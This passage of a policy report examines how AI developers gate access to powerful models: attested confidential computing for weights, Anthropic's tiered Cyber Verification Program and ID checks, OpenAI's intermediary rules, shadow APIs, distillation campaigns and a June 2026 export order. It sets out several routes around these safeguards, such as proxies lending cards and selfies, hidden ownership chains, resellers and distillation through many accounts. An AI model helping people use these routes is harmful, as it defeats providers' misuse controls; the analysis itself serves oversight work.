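NVIDIA has published a design much like this one for running a developer's model on a customer's premises. The developer keeps control of the weights and source code, while the customer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. NVIDIA also has a version for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage programs across groups of servers, in which the attestation covers the state of the graphics chip as well as the software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*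 describes putting the model inside a container image, a standard package for distributing software, and encrypting the package. The package can then move through normal distribution systems, unreadable until it reaches a machine that passes attestation.

Cohere uses the same technology to let customers check that the remote machine is running the expected software before they send any data to its Model Vault Encrypted service. Intel runs the service that verifies the attestation reports. Cohere calls that service independent, and it is independent of Cohere, but Intel may also have made the processor that produced the report.

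Anthropic still described its own version as research when it published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with the security company Pattern Labs. Its summary lists the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting the technology. Developers and chip makers have worked on the necessary parts, mostly to protect trade secrets and customer data. A company could use the same parts to enforce a risk tier, but it would have to write the policy linking the tier to the key.

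Protection takes computing time because the machine has to attest before it starts, decrypt a very large file, and encrypt data it would otherwise transfer unencrypted. Measured overheads for these designs are hard to find, so a buyer would need to time its own model with protection on and off. It would also need to measure start-up separately from the speed of answers, since a start-up delay of several minutes matters little to a server that runs for weeks.

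### Who can still get round it

The company now trusts the chip maker instead of the firm's administrators. If someone obtained the maker's signing keys, or a government forced the maker to misuse them, a machine with no protection could produce a convincing report. The company also has to trust its own staff, because NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes a dishonest administrator of the attestation or key-release service from the threats the design can withstand. It also excludes flaws in the software that runs the model, and that software handles the decrypted weights.

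Physical access is the most serious limit for export controls. NVIDIA does not claim to stop physical attacks, or side channels, in which an attacker learns secrets from effects such as timing. Cohere's *Security Model* lists both among the remaining risks, and gives electrical measurements and probing of the chip as examples of what someone with the hardware could try. A data-centre operator has the hardware for as long as it likes. An ordinary company probably has neither the skill nor the motive for such an attack, but a government that wants the weights may have both. Ansari found none of the mechanisms he surveyed adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

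A customer could collect many answers from even a perfectly protected machine and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of the original model's capability without access to the encrypted file. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft circulated through the IETF, an internet standards body, warns that protecting the weights file is therefore not enough.

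The attestation report also identifies a machine and its software, but not the people who use them. If Marram's label excludes a certain firm's employees, the key server can confirm that the model is running behind the right filters on a genuine chip in an approved customer's rack, but it cannot detect whether one of those employees is using the model.

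## Checks on users of hosted models

Unlike a key server, the provider of a hosted model can ask users who they are and read each request they send. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on this to run trusted-access programmes, in which they block certain capabilities for the general public and unblock them for users they have verified. These programmes specify who may use a dangerous capability, which a capability level alone does not. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help-centre article, describes one in detail.

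A security-testing firm in Lisbon might ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) for a weakness in the firm's own customer portal. A criminal planning to steal through the portal would ask for the same code. Anthropic checks the firm's location, ownership, identity and line of work when the firm signs up or applies, and may recheck them later. With every request, it checks the login, the workspace and the content.

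The firm has to apply from the account it plans to use, because Anthropic treats a Claude account and a Claude Console account, which programmers use, as separate organisations. Approval for one doesn't carry over to the other.

### Location and ownership

Anthropic supports only certain countries and regions, which don't include China or Russia. A new version of its Supported Regions Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the policy bars anyone from using Claude in an unsupported region. It also bars any organisation that is incorporated or headquartered in such a region, or is controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the policy part of each business customer's contract.

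Anthropic called the new version a clarification, and much of it repeated earlier rules. Anthropic's 2025 *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* had already barred companies controlled by unsupported jurisdictions, including any company more than 50 per cent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered there. One reason was that such companies could use Claude to advance their own AI development, for example through distillation.

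Indirect ownership is hard to see from a sign-up form. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 80 per cent of the Lisbon firm, multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48 per cent, which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company controls the Dutch company, which controls the firm, so the rule on control would still exclude the firm. Portuguese records might show only a Dutch shareholder.

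A provider therefore has to combine several signals, each of which answers a narrower question than the policy asks.

| Signal | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The connection came through a machine in a certain country | Where the user is, if they relay traffic through another country; who they are |
| Payment method | Someone with a card from that country paid | Who uses the account, and where |
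| Identity document and selfie | The person in front of the camera matches a document from a certain government | Where that person lives, whom they work for, and who logs in tomorrow |
| Company registration | A company of that name exists at that address | Who owns or controls it |
| Ownership records | Who holds the declared shares | Control through contracts or stand-ins, and sales since the last filing |

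Checking that signals agree helps somewhat. Anthropic has told customers with declined cards to make sure that the billing address matches the card's country of origin, which stops careless mismatches. But a person in Moscow could get around such checks if a cousin in Lisbon provided a Portuguese card and network address and took the selfie used to verify identity.

### The identity check

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026, before the June order that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that the company at first described the checks as applying to a "small number of cases". A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July formally set out the checks for Free, Pro and Max accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to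 Verify With Government ID*.

To verify their identity with Anthropic, users photograph a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects the images.

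The policy depends on residence and corporate control, neither of which a passport establishes, and users have had trouble working out what Anthropic infers from one. *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), from the Russian technology site The Geek, explains that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company isn't excluded because of citizenship. But Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause.

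Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed results. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), one user described passing a check on 31 October but losing the account after a second check on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports.

These reports don't establish a nationality ban. An account banned after a passport check could have been banned for old connections from Moscow, for being resold or for breaking another rule, and people who pass the check have little reason to post about it. The written policy also doesn't show how reviewers apply it. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many people it has checked and how many accounts it has closed, but it had released neither total by 12 November.

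### The three tiers

Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which covered certain Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, each covering Mythos and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. The tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes its cyber safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
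| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews have been running late | None |

The Lisbon firm wants an exploit written, so it needs Red Team Access. A well-known testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm without one has to show four things:

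- business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year

If a firm qualifies only for Defense Access at first, Anthropic grants that access while it reviews the rest of the request. Anthropic examines every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. To qualify, an applicant has to show what work it can't do under Red Team Access, even if it runs a power station.

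Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval at any tier. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists broader grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

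Approval normally covers only the firm's own code, products and systems. The firm needs a separate approval to offer a service such as testing a client's portal, even if the exploit is identical. In the simplest approved arrangement, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives a finished report but doesn't prompt the model or see its raw output.

Each tier also has security conditions. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). API keys, the secret strings that programs send with their requests, must expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, members must use a phishing-resistant login method, such as a hardware key that won't work on a fake login page, and programs must use short-lived credentials instead of API keys. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, company-domain accounts, devices under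 the organisation's control, limited outbound network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

Applicants attest to these controls, so the reliability of each attestation depends on the applicant. Anthropic can use software to check whether an API key has expired, but not whether a firm ran a background check on its newest tester.

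### Workspaces and credentials

On most business products, Anthropic issues a grant to an approved organisation, but the grant has no effect until an administrator attaches it to a group of users. In the Claude Console, that group is a workspace, which has its own members and credentials. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a grant affects only the API traffic from workspaces that meet its requirements.

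The Lisbon firm's administrator creates a workspace called "portal-test", adds four testers and switches on Red Team Access. The Cyber Verification Program doesn't allow grants on the default workspace, so the firm's billing software, which runs there, keeps the ordinary safeguards. If the administrator leaves API keys on, the workspace stays inactive. (For the two higher tiers, the programme's article asks applicants to attest that they replace keys every seven days, but its Console instructions require them to turn keys off entirely.)

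A tester's request must include a valid session or token for that workspace. An expired session produces an authentication error. A request for a restricted model from the wrong workspace can return a 404 ("not found") error.

The seat limit errs toward denying access. Every organisation administrator counts toward the limit, so a company with 72 testers and four administrators would exceed the Red Team limit of 75 by one. All its workspaces with a Red Team grant would lose access until it removed someone.

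On Team plans, Defense Access switches on automatically for every user, and a company cannot exclude groups such as its sales department. This is convenient for a small company where everyone does some security work, but it extends the relaxed safeguards to people Anthropic has not individually checked.

Of all these controls, the workspace grant comes closest to Anderson's requirement that the check always run, because the service consults it for each request. The ownership check does not run on each request, so if a buyer in an unsupported region acquired the Lisbon firm, the same testers could log in the next day with the same credentials, and nothing in their requests would reveal the sale.

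### The request classifier

A request classifier is software that reads a request, and sometimes the model's answer, to estimate whether it belongs to a forbidden category. Cycode, a security company that joined the programme, describes two categories in Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, have clear legitimate applications.

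A grant relaxes the blocks on dual-use work but not those on the prohibited category. In every tier, Anthropic still forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request in which the user states a malicious intent. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, don't change either. The Lisbon firm could get its exploit, but a question about biological viruses from the same workspace would face the usual safeguards.

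The classifier can't verify that the firm owns the portal. A tester could paste in the address of a competitor's website and describe it as the firm's own. Anthropic deals with this indirectly by asking in-house and government red teams, when they apply, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

If the classifier blocks the exploit by mistake, the tester can ask the administrator to check the grant and workspace. In a September email to one member, Anthropic (2026) also offered a form for reporting legitimate requests that the system had blocked. A provider could instead pass a doubtful request to a weaker model, which would let ordinary work continue. Anthropic's programme article describes refusals and classifier blocks, but no such fallback. A provider that uses one needs to tell the customer which model answered, because a tester might otherwise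 take a weaker model's failure to find a flaw as evidence that the portal is safe.

Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it retain data so that it can look for cyber misuse. By default, members must also let people review the requests its automated systems flag. A single request for an exploit may look harmless until a reviewer sees twenty more against unrelated companies. However, organisations that already had permission to use Fable or Mythos models without data retention can use the programme on the same terms for internal work. If one of them misused it, an investigator would have much less to examine.

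### Access through cloud platforms

Many companies buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Anthropic's decision has to reach another company's permission system. The customer first links its cloud account to its Anthropic account. On Amazon's cloud it enters a 12-digit account number and creates a special role, and on Google's it enters a project ID and runs a command. This proves that whoever made the link has administrative power over the cloud account, but it doesn't identify everyone who will use the account later.

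Google's Agent Platform also requires consent at several points. For each project, the customer must turn on the tier, open the Claude model and accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum. The customer must then turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location used in that project.

Anthropic has tightened the setup on some platforms. In October, an approved tier applied automatically to every workspace in a linked account on Claude Platform on AWS. By early December, according to the instructions, the administrator had to turn the tier on for the linked account.

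Amazon Bedrock, a separate service, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations with a data-retention exemption. The limit is consistent, since the retention rule didn't apply to those customers anyway, but it means the only members using Bedrock are ones whose requests Anthropic has agreed not to keep.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

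OpenAI relies more on the contract. *Ζητήστε πρόσβαση στο Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Greek edition of its business application page, asks for details of the organisation and its intended work, followed by a check of a government identity document and basic company information. The customer warrants that its answers are true and must report any material change. If the customer is honest, this covers some changes that a login check would miss.

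OpenAI ties approval to an organisation ID, API keys and named user IDs. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and may not share the credentials or sell the capabilities without OpenAI's written consent. If someone misuses the credentials, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. Anthropic's public article gives applicants far more detail about what evidence will suffice, while OpenAI's terms are more explicit about who is liable.

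The companies also differ on government work. OpenAI has a separate track for approved users doing defensive work in support of a government mission. Contractors may use it only for that work, and OpenAI bans offensive operations even on this track.

The terms on the August version of the page don't name the models they cover or list the functions they unlock. A company with Trusted Access therefore couldn't tell from them how much it would get of the cyber capability that OpenAI withholds from the public version of GPT-6 Astra, released the following month. OpenAI acknowledges on the page that it doesn't expect the scheme to prevent every misuse.

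### How often the checks are wrong

The classifier can block legitimate work or miss a harmful request, and reviewers can approve an unsuitable applicant. Neither company's programme page gives a rate for any of these errors. Anthropic acknowledges that members may still have permitted work refused or blocked, but does not estimate how often.

Suppose a service receives a million security-related requests, 100 of them from attackers. Its classifier blocks 95 of those 100 and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000 legitimate requests. If verified professionals sent 8,000 of the wrongly blocked requests, relaxing the classifier for them would prevent most of these errors. But if ten of the attackers' requests came from a firm that had gained entry to the programme under false pretences, those would probably get through as well. Judging whether the trade-off is worthwhile requires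 knowing both the classifier's error rate and the reviewers'.

The closest published figure comes from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers revenue from before Anthropic restricted or closed the accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and 5 to 7 per cent of that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The actual share in that quarter may have been different, because Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September.

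This figure measures revenue rather than requests, so it isn't a miss rate for the cyber classifier. The filing doesn't identify the customers, and one unauthorised reseller with heavy traffic could account for more of the total than a thousand hackers. The figure also includes only violations that Anthropic has found, and the company warned that better monitoring might change the estimate. Still, it is large enough to show that paying customers often broke the rules for some time before Anthropic acted against them. Anthropic expects the share of revenue tied to such accounts to shrink, but it cautioned that some users could get around its safeguards or return through new accounts.

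Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a running model and found that the commercial building blocks for fifteen were already in use. However, his ratings measure whether the technology is available, and they hold only for a cooperative provider facing users of low or medium skill. A more capable user could spread requests over many accounts so that none looks suspicious alone.

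### Privacy and access objections

The identity check creates a sensitive collection of documents and face images. Persona's process produces facial geometry templates, which Gadget Review notes count as biometric data. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported a concern that the information might be used for other purposes. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on the data or allow its use for marketing, and that the images stay with Persona. Anthropic's staff can still view the records held there, for example to decide an appeal, and the records can be obtained through valid legal demands.

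Anthropic uses a more private design for the simpler question of a user's age. Its *Age assurance on Claude* describes a check in which another company, Yoti, deletes the images once it has established the user's age and sends Anthropic only a pass or fail. A similar system could report that a person had a valid document without revealing their name or nationality. It would suit someone who only needs to prove that they are real, but Anthropic would have less information when a banned user appeals or when it has to match a security researcher's claimed credentials to a name.

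Restricting access by category also excludes some competent defenders. An independent researcher, even one with a good record, can't apply for Red Team Access, and an honest company may be refused because its government could force it to hand over access. European operators may object to the US government's part in deciding who gets Specialized Access. Anthropic responds that most critical-infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, and that it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. A refused applicant can try again after seven days, and a user who believes a ban was wrong can appeal. However, some users have complained that support pages repeatedly redirected them, according to EconoTimes.

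Retention is especially awkward for security firms, because a request to test a system may describe an unrepaired flaw in it. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues, who find that compute governance already faces serious domestic privacy hurdles, and argues that monitoring individual requests raises them further. Anthropic has proposed a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations would keep the data in cloud storage they control. In early December 2026 the company was still taking registrations of interest.

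## Access through resellers and other platforms

Many people use a hosted model without having an account with its developer. A tester at the Lisbon security firm might work in a coding tool that sends her requests to a model router, a service that offers one connection to many companies' models. The router might buy its access from a cloud platform, which has an agreement with the developer:

tester → coding tool → router → cloud platform → developer

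Each company in the chain knows its own customer. The coding tool has the tester's email address and payment card, but the router may know only the coding tool, and the cloud platform only the router. Even if Anthropic has approved the Lisbon firm for Red Team Access, the request arrives with nothing linking it to that approval, so the tester gets the ordinary safeguards. It would be worse if the router had an approved account and used it for everyone, because all its customers would then get the relaxed safeguards.

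### What the developer can see

Some gateways forward an API key that the user obtained from the developer, so the developer can still identify the account and apply its tier. Others sell access on their own key, which makes thousands of people look like one customer to the developer.

| Last company before the developer | What the developer can identify | Where the user's identity is lost | What happens to the tier |
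|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The customer's cloud account, if the customer has linked it | Among the staff who share the account | It applies to the linked account |
| Coding tool | The tool, and any user who has enrolled with the developer | At the tool, for everyone else | It survives only for enrolled users |
| Router using its own key | The router, and perhaps a code for each user | At the router | It is lost unless the router and developer have arranged to pass it on |
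| Unauthorised reseller | An account that may be in a stranger's name | At the reseller | The user gets whatever the borrowed account has |

OpenAI's partial remedy is the safety identifier, a code that a platform attaches to a user's requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, it is a stable way to trace activity to one end user. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the company's new rules for intermediaries, explains that OpenAI doesn't learn who that user is. The platform keeps the record that connects codes to people.

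If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it can block that person's identifier without blocking the platform's other users. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this for GPT-5, mainly for suspicious biological or chemical requests. But OpenAI couldn't unblock an individual identifier, even if it had blocked the user by mistake. It also relied on the platform to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because a new account could come with a new identifier.

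OpenAI may temporarily withdraw an organisation's access to certain models if its suspicious cybersecurity traffic exceeds a threshold. If the organisation is a router, suspicious traffic from a few customers could therefore interrupt access to those models for all the others.

The identifier does not include a tier. OpenAI can use it to tell that two requests came from the same person, but not whether anyone has verified that person as a security professional.

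### Anthropic's enrolment links

Anthropic deals directly with end users in its Cyber Verification Program. A user of a coding tool requests an enrolment link from the tool, opens it and signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal with a free Anthropic account. This connects their tool profile to that account. The user then applies to the programme and, if approved, turns on the tier for the linked profile. Enrolment links expire quickly, and only platforms that support the programme can issue them.

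The tool doesn't need access to the user's identity documents, but it must correctly report which profile each request came from. A dishonest operator could attach one approved tester's profile to every user's requests. Anthropic would then have to notice from the traffic that thousands of people seemed to be using a single tester's profile.

Anthropic offers Defense Access and Red Team Access through resellers and other platforms, but not Specialized Access, the tier for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. A power company's testers who usually work in another company's coding tool would have to leave it to use this tier. The programme's help article gives no reason for the limit. The limit keeps the least restricted access on routes with fewer intermediaries.

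Approved members can't yet build the relaxed model into products for their own customers. Anthropic calls such a product constrained if its users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, and unconstrained otherwise. In October 2026, Anthropic was accepting only expressions of interest in either kind. The operator of an unconstrained product would be close to a reseller, since its customers could write their own instructions to a model with reduced safeguards.

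### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI gives intermediaries more of the work. Its *We’re updating our Usage Policies* announced approval requirements for "model-access intermediaries", effective 20 November 2026. Existing agreements, including any express permissions in them, continue to apply, so a cloud company already allowed by contract to offer OpenAI's models may have little new to do.

The rule covers services that give other people direct access to an OpenAI model, naming routers and AI gateways as examples, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A company doesn't need approval to use a model for a feature of its own app, although the other policies still apply. The rule therefore clearly covers a shop that sells GPT connections but not a recipe app that has GPT suggest dinners. A general chat app is harder to classify because it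 is the company's own product, but if it passes every message straight to the model, its users get much the same thing as a router's customers.

An approved service must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and act on what it finds. It must also align its enforcement, though the two press accounts differ on how widely. EconoTimes describes alignment across the operator's own services, while Huxiu says that a user banned from one company's site must not be able to use another's.

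Huxiu's version would require competitors to recognise the same person. Safety identifiers don't make that possible if each company makes up its own codes, because the same person may be "u-4471" at one router and "k92" at another. The companies would have to compare something more revealing, such as email addresses, card numbers or passports.

An intermediary that breaks the rules can lose its access to the models. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and customers can appeal. According to Huxiu, OpenAI has also promised to make proportionate decisions based on documented behaviour, and to reconsider a restriction if the operator resolves the original concern. Losing access would seriously harm a company built around OpenAI's models, but would matter much less to an anonymous seller who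 can quickly reopen under another name.

### Shadow interfaces

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies anonymous sellers of this kind and calls their services shadow APIs. An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another. A shadow API sells access using its own credentials, bypasses the developer's regional restrictions and doesn't document where its access comes from. The definition excludes services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and the router OpenRouter, which disclose their sources.

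The team began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024, of which 2,113 had public code. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow service. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of those services, found more projects and addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up.

The final list had 17 services, whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 research papers, including 116 that conferences or journals had accepted. Work connected with the most popular service had more than 5,900 citations by December 2025. These figures cover only researchers who published their code, so they don't measure how many businesses or criminals use the same services.

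Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four of the services had closed by the time the team finished the paper. An approval scheme has little effect on such sellers unless the developer can find and close the accounts they use.

Zhang and colleagues tested three services in depth, examining 24 endpoints that were each sold as a particular model from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. To check which model each endpoint was serving, they asked it specially chosen questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's.

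On a set of medical questions, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent, while the versions from the three shadow services scored about 37 per cent. Substituting a cheaper model would explain the gap, but so might a technical fault. The researchers report evidence of substitution only where the fingerprint matched a specific other model, and even then they call it supporting evidence rather than proof. They don't extend the result to the 14 services they didn't test. Huxiu attributes the poorer answers mainly to throttling and extra filtering by the sellers, but the study's measurements can't establish that cause.

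The remaining ten endpoints matter more for enforcement, because a buyer in a blocked region who gets the real GPT-5 has bypassed a restriction on it, while a buyer who gets a weaker model has only been cheated. Not all ten involve bypassing a restriction, since the sample included DeepSeek's models as well as American ones, and passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee that a model is genuine.

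Substituting one model for another can also distort the evidence behind a label. In one team's safety tests, some shadow services had lower harmfulness scores than the official model, and others had scores nearly twice as high. A researcher who tested a model through one of these services could publish a danger rating based on the wrong model.

Some relays are dangerous to their customers. Huxiu describes another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, which tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to take cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. A security firm that sent details of an unpatched flaw through such a relay could expose them to an attacker.

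### Distillation through resold access

A large buyer may want a model's answers for distillation, which means using them to train its own model. The original weights stay on the developer's servers, so an export classification for weights, such as 4E091, would not have applied.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from resellers to get round its regional limits. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

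Anthropic claims high confidence in all three attributions. It cites network addresses, request metadata, other technical traces and, in some cases, reports from companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans.

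The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these matches. Shared resellers make attribution harder because a network address may belong to a service with many customers. Links to named employees would be stronger evidence than an address, if Anthropic's matches are right. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

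Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for *Fortune*, placed it in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate way to make smaller models, but it objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the evasion of its regional limits.

The totals also don't show how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic argues that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, and a count of exchanges can't separate their effect from that of the laboratory's own research.

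On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts on 24 and 25 July. Each account made fewer than four requests on average, so a limit on each account's usage would probably miss them. OpenAI later found a related group of more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped their activity by 28 July. The policy update that introduced the approval rule also bans using OpenAI's models or their answers to train a rival, including through a third party.

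A distilled model has new weights, so a signature or hash can't link it to the original, and its new owner decides how to label it. Anthropic warns that such a model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A filter that blocks attack code keeps those answers out of the training data. But according to Anthropic, the distillation campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and software tool use, most of which ordinary customers are allowed to request.

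US export law may not fill the gap. The government could argue that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to releasing its technology. The Harvard Law Review essay gives two reasons to doubt this. First, BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Second, the essay compares distillation with reconstructing source code from object code, which is slow but possible, and the deemed export rule exempts object code despite that possibility.

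### Should intermediaries verify their customers?

The argument for requiring resellers to identify their customers is that a router selling access through its own API key may be the only company able to do so. If it doesn't, the developer has to choose between tolerating an abuser and cutting off the whole router. The Anthropic campaigns also suggest that a banned customer can return through a reseller faster than the developer can close accounts.

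Small firms would find the cost hardest to bear. OpenRouter, which Huxiu considers the best placed to win approval, charges a 5.5 per cent fee when customers add credit. A small router that charged the same fee and had 1,000 customers each buying $20 of credit a month would collect $1,100 in monthly fees. If an outside company charged $2 per identity check, checking every customer once would cost $2,000, and the router would also have to pay people to investigate misuse. A large router could spread its investigators' salaries over far more customers. Huxiu suggests that the approval requirement may also shield the leading routers that pass it from competition, though it was writing before OpenAI's rule took effect.

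How much privacy users lose depends on what information routers must collect. The relay b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, lets people log in through a blockchain and pay anonymously. Huxiu reported that b.ai had more than two million users by early July 2026, and expects that it will have to either change substantially or stop offering GPT. Some of those users may be hiding misuse, but a person asking about an illness or a hostile employer also has reason to stay anonymous. Requiring every router to collect passports would also create many more places from which they could be stolen.

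Stricter checks could also send customers elsewhere. Huxiu points out that relays already offer rival models, so customers can switch easily. Some sellers offer access through pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts at 5 to 30 per cent of the official price. If an honest router checked passports, these sellers would become more attractive unless developers also closed the accounts they use.

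A reasonable compromise would base the checks on the model's risk label. Every router could supply safety identifiers and investigate misuse, but only people who wanted access to a restricted tier would have to prove their identity, preferably to the developer or a specialist rather than to each router. Anthropic's enrolment links already work much like this. Its regional policy doesn't fit the compromise because it applies to all use of Claude. To enforce it fully, a router would need to establish the location and ownership of every company that used Claude, even for low-risk work such as editing a spreadsheet.

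## The June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic set the terms of its regional policy and could decide how to enforce them. In June 2026 the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction that Anthropic had not designed and had no time to prepare for.

### From launch to return

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme, received Mythos.

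At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement, an individual licence to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

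The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had often used such letters for chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually require a chip exporter to get a licence to deal with specific parties. A chip maker can check its orders for those parties, but the letter to Anthropic named none because it covered every foreign person in the world.

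| Date | Government action | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Requires a licence for both models | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Exempts listed organisations, for Mythos only | No customers | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them |
| 30 June | Lifts the requirement for both models | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
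| 1 July | None | The public | Approved US organisations |

The exemption of 26 June covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026).

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic says the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. None of the signals its gateway could check establishes whether someone is a foreign person under US export law.

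The letter used the term "foreign person", which section 772.1 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) defines. According to the Harvard Law Review essay's paraphrase, the definition excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents and includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead referred to "any foreign national", and Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's own non-citizen employees. Rozenshtein also reads the rule as not covering permanent residents, so "non-citizen" was too broad.

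Suppose two engineers with Indian passports work for the same company in Texas, one with a green card and the other on a temporary work visa. The order would have barred only the engineer on the visa. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have needed proof of their US immigration status, as well as proof of citizenship or residence from every American customer.

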